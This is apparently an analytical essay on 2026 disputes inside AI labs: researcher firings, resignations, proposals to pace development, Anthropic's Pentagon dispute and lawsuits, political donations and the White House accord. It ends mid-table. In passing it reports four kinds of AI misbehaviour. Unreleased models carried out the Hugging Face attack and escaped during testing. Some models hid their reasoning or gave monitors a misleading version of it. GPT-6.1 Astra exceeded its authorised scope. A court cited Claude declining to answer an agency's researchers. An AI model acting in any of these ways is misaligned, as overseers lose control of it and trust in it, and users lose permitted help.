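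OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the messaging app Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. Curi reported that OpenAI said the three had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

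The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled, and that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says the company accused him of dealing with a third party through unapproved channels. He and Balesni say it also objected to their use of disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

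Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

Neither account is complete, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. It could still show that it treated the three like other employees, for example by saying how many others used Signal for work and what happened to them. The researchers could publish their chats with Greenblatt if OpenAI allowed it.

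Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a personal stake in the matter, but a dismissal can discourage other staff even if the company had good grounds for it. Staff don't know exactly what the three did, so a cautious employee will avoid anything that might resemble it.

In October the three wrote to OpenAI's board, urging the company to work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that keeping models monitorable needs an industry-wide commitment, "including from OpenAI". About seven weeks after the firings, Pachocki made a public proposal that shared much of the researchers' purpose. OpenAI's leaders seem to have objected less to the aim than to how the three pursued it, but the firings meant that people who had pushed for the commitment could no longer help negotiate it.

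### Coxon's resignation

Days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He called the report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". In posts on 8 September he accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, had quit shortly before. Benton said people had no way to oversee the models at the scale at which companies were training them.

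Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* notes that Coxon released no internal documents and described no specific misconduct. He showed that an informed insider was frightened enough to give up his job, but outsiders who doubted his judgement had little else to examine. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the safety fears "made up".

His colleagues supported his warning. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes a message from one Anthropic employee: "Jacob took the group chat public." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote on X that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". They were still working at Anthropic as it prepared to sell its shares to the public.

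The Irish Times' account draws on a dozen employees at several companies. Six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Others organised across companies, in groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Executives had reasons to hesitate. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public, feared that an agreement to slow down could break antitrust law, and had Chinese competitors to consider.

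At a staff meeting that week, Altman gave employees part of what they wanted, saying OpenAI was willing to slow down if its rivals did too.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that preventing harm also required "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement". He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

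1. Each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. They would check training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

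Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Financial Express's *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He didn't propose the pause that some employees wanted. His second essay, in November, added an outline of legislation that would let the state block the training or release of models that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The legislation would also make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.

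Such a law would let a safety researcher who lost an argument with an executive appeal to an official with power over the company. It would also remove the executive's best reason for refusing, since competitors would face the same limit. Until it passes, though, the executive can support the law publicly and still refuse the researcher privately without being inconsistent.

### Pachocki's proposal of common limits

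At OpenAI the most senior call for restraint came from Pachocki, the chief scientist, who was both a researcher and an executive. He had signed the summer's employee letter asking the US government to pace AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his September view that no lab had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at that speed for much longer.

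On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on limits and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A token is a word or piece of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

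A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely options. At 50%, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit shared between labs would set a minimum. Each lab would promise not to train a model to a perplexity below, say, 3 until researchers had reached an agreed safety milestone.

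A single number is useful in a dispute inside a company because a safety researcher and a product manager could calculate it from the same text and get the same answer, which they can't do with a phrase such as "significant risk". Labs would still have to use the same test text and adjust for the different ways their models divide it into tokens.

But models with equally low perplexity can differ in how dangerous they are. Two models might predict ordinary text equally well, while one has also had months of reinforcement learning on breaking into computers. A limit on perplexity alone would treat them alike. Pachocki seems to have allowed for this by including "other measurements".

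Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. One milestone he had in mind was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, however, that nobody had settled how to measure such a milestone or who would verify it.

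Rivals would also have to trust each other. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia calls the split between OpenAI and Anthropic "deeply personal". At a summit in India in February, Altman and Amodei wouldn't hold hands for a group photograph with the prime minister. Their bad relationship needn't stop a treaty, but it makes each less likely to believe the other's measurements.

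### Did staff move the executives, or did incidents move both?

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown: AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a stronger model might do. In 2023, he had thought calls for a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to act coherently by themselves or to deceive people in serious ways. He wrote that the situation was now "totally different", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

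Some of the timing supports him. In July, well before Coxon resigned, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Amodei may also have begun before 8 September, since four days is a short time to write a 3,800-word essay and commit a company to letting in outside evaluators. Curi reports a similar view from people close to the companies, who say executives adapted as incidents drew scrutiny and the political backlash grew.

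Staff also deserve some of the credit, because they helped turn this incident into public evidence. Korbak pressed for METR to have more access, and Greenblatt, who had publicly urged an investigation, helped carry it out. METR's report then moved Coxon, whose resignation brought the matter to people who would never have read the report. Without these three, executives might have treated the attack as a security failure and only repaired the test environment.

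Staff also seem to have had some success in influencing decisions when no accident had forced a change. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The claim comes partly from people who want to look influential, and an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its technology.

A fairer test compares what staff asked for with what they got. Some asked for a pause, and executives offered outside evaluators and slower progress if others agreed to it. Anthropic later went further and delayed a training run, which it disclosed to investors on 26 October, less than seven weeks after Coxon resigned. Amodei says no incident caused the delay, so it is somewhat better evidence that staff had influence, although executives can also act on their own convictions. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's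 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to alignment and safety. These transfers could matter more than the delay if they last.

### Whether to release stronger models, or train them

By late November employees were arguing about whether some models should ever leave the lab. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale. Researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, according to the sources, and some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

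Some staff wanted to keep the strongest models for internal use only, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits first or no longer understood how serious the risks were. Worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so the two dozen sources may not represent their colleagues, but it is unlikely that so many people misunderstood their own workplace.

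Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but offers much less protection from a model that its makers can't control. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and a lab that can't sell its best model still has a strong reason to use it for research on the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

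The proposal would also change who can object to how a company uses its models. A public release invites complaints from customers, independent researchers and regulators. If the company keeps a model internal, only its employees and any outsiders it gives access to can object. Those employees would need stronger protection than they have now.

### GPT-6.1 Astra as a test of the rules

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is a counterexample to the claim that safety staff always lose, because the company gave up a release in a very competitive market over a problem its testers found.

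The decision is weaker evidence that formal rules can bind executives. Customers who let an AI agent work on their computers don't want it to exceed its permissions, so a sensible product manager might have made the same decision. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and another escape would have been disastrous. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and could use without trouble, but that crossed a threshold for catastrophic risk. If OpenAI held back that model even though its executives wanted to sell it, that would show that the framework or the board's committee had real power.

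Release rules also apply too late for an agent that escapes during testing. OpenAI published a new framework on 18 November that covers a model's whole life, according to the Chinese news article *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them", 凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to Amodei's second essay that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and use since the summer. A researcher at OpenAI who objects to a training run may therefore be able to cite a written rule months before anyone discusses a launch date.

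### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Staff would have a stronger position if outsiders could confirm what they say. Anthropic has given METR's people office space, computers and access to its internal systems. It told employees to share information with them, except for certain categories it considered likely to leak. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, who assessed its safety systems from inside.

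Under the arrangement at Anthropic, METR has already reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic might not have chosen to publicize that estimate. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase.

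Evaluators could also check promises that outsiders now have to take on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough for the run to start. METR's staff might be able to see the schedule and question the people who drew it up, but they couldn't order Anthropic to wait.

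Both labs have kept some control over what evaluators learn or publish. METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic excludes several categories, including the design of its models, a subject on which Korbak, Balesni and Wang had wanted companies to make a commitment. An evaluator might notice that a new model writes down less of its reasoning, but would find it hard to tell, without knowing the design, whether the company had chosen this or could reverse it.

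Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. METR can interview people at Anthropic, but someone who has watched a rival lab fire three people after a dispute over outside contacts may say little. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff can talk to auditors. Such rules would take a lab very little effort, and would let a researcher who has lost an argument with an executive raise the issue with METR without guessing whether they could be fired for it.

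## How dealings with government divide a lab

A government can embarrass a lab, as outside evaluators can, but it can also scare off the lab's customers, change the law and delay its next model. A lab therefore needs people who get on with officials, and their work can bring them into conflict with both researchers and product staff. Officials may want the lab to remove limits that researchers consider essential, and a donation that pleases the White House may lead customers to cancel their subscriptions.

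### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit Anthropic later brought, recounts this history. Judge Rita Lin listed most of these facts as undisputed, so they are more reliable than either side's press statements.

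The military's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the public one. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but never for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without a person making the decision). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

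Amodei refused to let Claude run autonomous weapons because he thought it wasn't yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He refused to let it be used for mass surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of spying that existing law wasn't written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be wrong. Better models and more testing could settle the first disagreement but not the second, which is about goals.

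The Pentagon thought an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how to use its weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time for an exception. If so, he had good reason to worry about having to call a supplier during a battle. But Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or switch it off. The two limits existed only in a contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

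### The ultimatum

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February 2026. According to Heck, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

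On 26 February Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

At its full value, the contract would have brought in about $25 million a quarter, or roughly 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's ban on contractors was much more serious, since many large companies sell something to the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate. Still, a disagreement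 over two clauses had become a threat to the whole business, including sales of Claude to banks and software firms.

### Why a deal was so hard to reach

The two sides kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and attached what seems to have been new contract language. The same day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter formally designating it a supply chain risk.

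That day The Information also published a message Amodei had written to his employees on the night of the ban. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and said that officials disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't supported Trump. He apologised for the tone the next day. The leak is unlikely to have helped the talks, though nothing in Lin's order shows that it ended them, and the government later cited the message in court. A chief executive who wants to reassure worried researchers may need to say things that would infuriate the officials the company is negotiating with.

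Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a Pentagon deal after the clash, and that any agreement an AI company makes with Washington now also has to satisfy its top scientists. She doesn't say what the researchers objected to. The political scientist Robert Putnam explained a similar problem between countries in 1988. Their negotiators have to agree with each other and then win approval at home.

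Suppose the Pentagon would accept up to 3 limits on military use in a contract, and Anthropic's executives want at least 2. The two sides can settle on 2 or 3. If the researchers would revolt over anything below 3, the executives can truthfully say they can't accept fewer, and they may get all 3. If the researchers insist on 4, there is no deal. Demanding staff can therefore strengthen a lab's negotiators or prevent a deal, depending on how many limits the government will accept.

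Hegseth had a similar problem. He had announced that the Pentagon's position "has never wavered and will never waver", so accepting even one limit would have looked like a retreat.

A new model improved relations with other parts of the government. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws in software, and briefed senior officials on it. Amodei and White House officials held talks on 17 April that Anthropic described as constructive. Meanwhile, Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use products from other suppliers, including xAI, Google and six more companies, in its classified systems.

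### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In March Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than the military's need for AI during a war.

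The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, a reasonable concern about the product is enough |
| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes, it punished Anthropic for public criticism | No |
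| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin thought officials' own behaviour showed that their claim of a supply chain risk was a pretext. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, and officials raised the risk only after the dispute had become public. Michael was also still trying to sign a contract with a company that he had just described as hostile. Lin wrote that the government could choose any AI supplier it liked, but couldn't make an example of one for its "arrogance".

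The appeals judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic hadn't acted in bad faith. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they still thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about a model that might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The judges cited an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions. Lin had discussed what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, noting that the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required a hostile motive.

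In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, makes the best case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weak reason to bar its contractors from using Claude for work such as accounting.

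In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the Anthropic ruling. They warned that no company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might bring a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

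Until it does, Anthropic remains shut out. The day after its shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk because it wouldn't let the military use its software for weapons development or battlefield management. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, notes that the shares were falling back towards their offer price that morning. It also cites CNBC's report that the Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in Iran after the talks collapsed.

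The dispute helped some people at Anthropic and hurt others. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude alongside caution among government contractors. Unusually, the position safety researchers wanted also helped consumer sales, but it made things harder for the people responsible for federal contracts and relations with Washington.

### OpenAI takes the contract

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the deal respected much the same two limits, on domestic mass surveillance and on the use of force without human responsibility. But OpenAI had accepted the principle that Anthropic rejected, that the military could use the models for any lawful purpose. It relied on existing law, technical safeguards and staff with security clearances to keep the military within the limits.

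Many people wondered why the Pentagon had accepted terms from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for requesting. Within days, Altman conceded that he had rushed the announcement and it had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added wording to the agreement against surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, still resigned in early March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI replied that the agreement kept both as red lines and gave the company a workable way to support national security.

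On 13 March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about how AI could go catastrophically wrong. The OpenAI employees were asking a court to protect a rival from an official with whom OpenAI had just signed a contract.

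OpenAI's staff didn't stop the agreement, though they may have helped to change it. Customers were complaining at the same time, so it is hard to tell which group influenced Altman. A government contract can quickly become a problem for people who had no part in negotiating it. At OpenAI, product staff had to deal with angry users, and recruiters had to explain the deal to researchers who could easily work elsewhere.

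### When officials control the release date

By summer the government was also deciding when the public could use new models. On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

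David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the country was abandoning the strategy that would let it win the AI race. Investors were unhappy too. Mark Pincus, who has put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that it is hard to build a business around "a moving target".

A safety researcher who wants more time to test a model might welcome an official who can stop the release. But officials were mostly worried about national security, especially hacking, so they could easily disagree with researchers about which models to release. They also had no published standard comparable to a lab's safety framework. When the decision rests on officials' judgement, a lab has more reason to present its test results favourably, and staff with contacts in Washington become more important than those who ran the tests.

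A large political donation doesn't seem to have protected OpenAI from the delay. Its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main political fund supporting Trump, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic faced legal restrictions, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because their models also differed.

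### Brockman's second $25 million

Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, and promised the same amount in 2026. A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders gave the group another $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

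Before Trump's second term, Brockman's largest political donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton. He told WIRED that OpenAI's mission was "bigger than companies" and that he wanted to help politicians who supported AI when it was unpopular. Some of his colleagues accepted that the company had to deal with politicians but thought he was spending far more than the business needed. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, recounts that customers also objected and that an online campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions.

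At the end of September 2026 Brockman told staff, in a message that the New York Times obtained, that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes him as saying that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who supports regulating AI, claimed the decision as a victory for progressives. Brockman's remarks suggest that his colleagues were the reason, though they probably minded more because the super PAC had become so notorious outside the company.

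The victory was limited because Brockman didn't ask for his first $25 million back. In late October, Reuters found that Leading the Future was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races while OpenAI's executives were calling more loudly for federal safety rules. OpenAI says the donation was personal, which is legally true, but an official trying to work out what OpenAI wants will notice its president's political donations.

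Anthropic funded the other side as a company, giving $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two groups together spent $52.6 million on seats that were unlikely to change party, according to a New York Times analysis that Common Dreams summarises. The candidates AI groups backed almost always won, but the groups often backed people who were already ahead, so the wins are weak evidence of their influence.

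### State bills in Illinois and California

OpenAI has changed its position on state law more than Anthropic has. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, and argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, which became California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

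By autumn 2026, OpenAI had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Curi reported that employees said their own pressure had caused the change, while OpenAI said it was responding to what it was seeing in its technology.

Both explanations fit the timing. The Hugging Face attack in July gave executives a reason to take regulation more seriously and gave researchers a stronger case to put to them. Curi's sources also suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that once companies saw some regulation as inevitable, they concentrated on shaping it to suit themselves. A last-minute endorsement fits that explanation especially well, because a company gives up little by backing a bill that is likely to pass anyway.

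The donation is therefore better evidence of staff influence than the bills are. The donation, rather than OpenAI's technology, became a "distraction for people here", and Brockman could have kept giving money to the super PAC however capable the models were. To show that they changed the company's position on the bills, employees would need to point to a decision that executives reversed after staff objected. OpenAI could support its own account by publishing the internal test results that changed its position.

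### Economic research and advocacy

A smaller dispute concerns research that matters to politicians but has nothing to do with catastrophe. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on how AI could harm the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

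Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. He argued that a company that releases AI has to take responsibility for the results. OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work that helped the public and policymakers, and it had recently hired its first chief economist and widened the team's scope.

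Kwon's point is reasonable but doesn't answer the complaint. A company can publish only accurate studies and still mislead people if it holds back the ones about job losses. Government-relations staff have a strong incentive to hold them back, since a senator might quote such a study at a hearing. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by announcing its studies before anyone knows the results and then publishing all of them. Without these announcements, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI suppressed a study or its economists abandoned it because it wasn't any good.

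### A petition for slower progress

Researchers have also gone to the government without their employers. In July 2026, staff at frontier labs circulated a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to pace AI development. Curi reports that more than 1,000 people backed it. OpenAI's chief scientist was among the signers.

The letter put the labs' lobbyists in an awkward position. When a company says a rule would be unworkable, a legislator can now reply that the company's own scientists have asked for something stronger. A chief executive who wanted to slow down could also cite the letter as proof that his staff and his rivals' staff would support him. Two months later, Amodei gave his essay a title that used almost the same words as the letter. But over 1,000 signatures from several companies don't show what most employees think, and people who disagreed had no similar letter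 to sign.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models with internal controls, create teams to run those controls, work with outside auditors and set up independent committees to oversee the work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

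The accord is voluntary, but *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that promises like these can still affect what courts and regulators later consider reasonable conduct. They could also help safety researchers inside a company. If an executive wanted to skip a check on whether a model breaks into other systems, a researcher could reply that the company had promised the president it would run one. The July petition had asked for a slowdown, however, and the accord doesn't commit anyone to that.

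Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Its task is to keep America in the lead. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* ("Who will watch over artificial intelligence?") notes that Trump doesn't share the fear of losing control of AI that many experts and AI leaders have expressed. A lab's safety researchers and the officials responsible for the accord therefore start with very different ideas of its purpose.

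People in the same lab may not even use the same words. Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in October he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY". The order doesn't bind companies, but it makes "super intelligence", the name for what many alignment researchers fear most, the official term for any AI.

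On 3 December members of the force met the signatories, who agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company will apparently hire its own auditor, so it matters a lot whether the auditors can publish what they find. The arrangement would be seriously tested if an auditor reported a failure just before a profitable release.

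Anthropic attended that meeting less than two weeks after Michael had called the company a supply chain risk on television. The government, like a lab, contains groups that want different things. The White House wanted Anthropic's signature, cyber agencies wanted Mythos, and the Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions, so a concession that satisfied one might be useless with the others.

### "Neutered" or "an incredible partner"?

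Curi's sources disagree about how all this has affected OpenAI in Washington. A source close to the administration told her that OpenAI was no longer leading on policy and that its researchers had "neutered" the company. A White House official said OpenAI had been an incredible partner and cited the accord.

Both sources were anonymous and had a stake in the answer. The White House had just persuaded OpenAI to sign a voluntary agreement, and praising the signatories made the agreement look more important. The other source seems to have wanted a company that would fight regulation, so a safety researcher might see what this source called "neutering" as the company finally listening.

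The judgements are also about different things, so both could be right. OpenAI cooperates when the White House asks for something specific, such as a staged release or a signature. It has become less useful as an ally against state laws because it now supports some of them. Policymakers told Curi they were frustrated with companies that oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. Even a lobbyist who has a good relationship with an official has less to offer if colleagues may later contradict the company in public.

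OpenAI's researchers have made some positions harder for the company to hold, mainly outright opposition to regulation. But they haven't taken control of its policy, so "neutered" is too strong. OpenAI still endorses bills, holds a Pentagon contract and has a president who has given $50 million to political groups. The researchers couldn't stop the Pentagon agreement, and the company fired three of them two days after signing it.

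## Whether internal conflict has slowed AI development

Arguments inside a lab can affect how fast it works, how good its decisions are, what it builds and how many rivals it has. These effects can work against each other, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a dispute that delays one lab by a month may also lead a senior researcher to leave and found a competitor, which may speed up the industry as a whole.

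| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Speed | A lab progresses more slowly during its disputes than similar labs without them |
| Quality | A record of decisions that staff disputed, including those where the objectors were wrong |
| What gets built | A project that a lab started, changed or dropped because of a dispute |
| Number of competitors | Founders who would have stayed if not for a dispute, and whose companies build frontier models |

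Nobody outside the labs has all the evidence on whether internal conflict has slowed AI development. The effect on speed is the easiest to examine because outsiders can test the models a lab releases.

### OpenAI's test scores through its crises

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on dozens of tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average wouldn't work, because different models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead estimates an ability C for each model, a difficulty D for each test, and a number a for how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones:

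expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 27% on it, and a model with an ability of 150 should score 73%. Epoch looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-4o 128.8, o1 142.7, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The table lists the gains between these models alongside events inside the company at the time.

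| Period | Trouble inside OpenAI | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | Board fires Altman; Sutskever and Leike resign | 3.0 | 2.6 |
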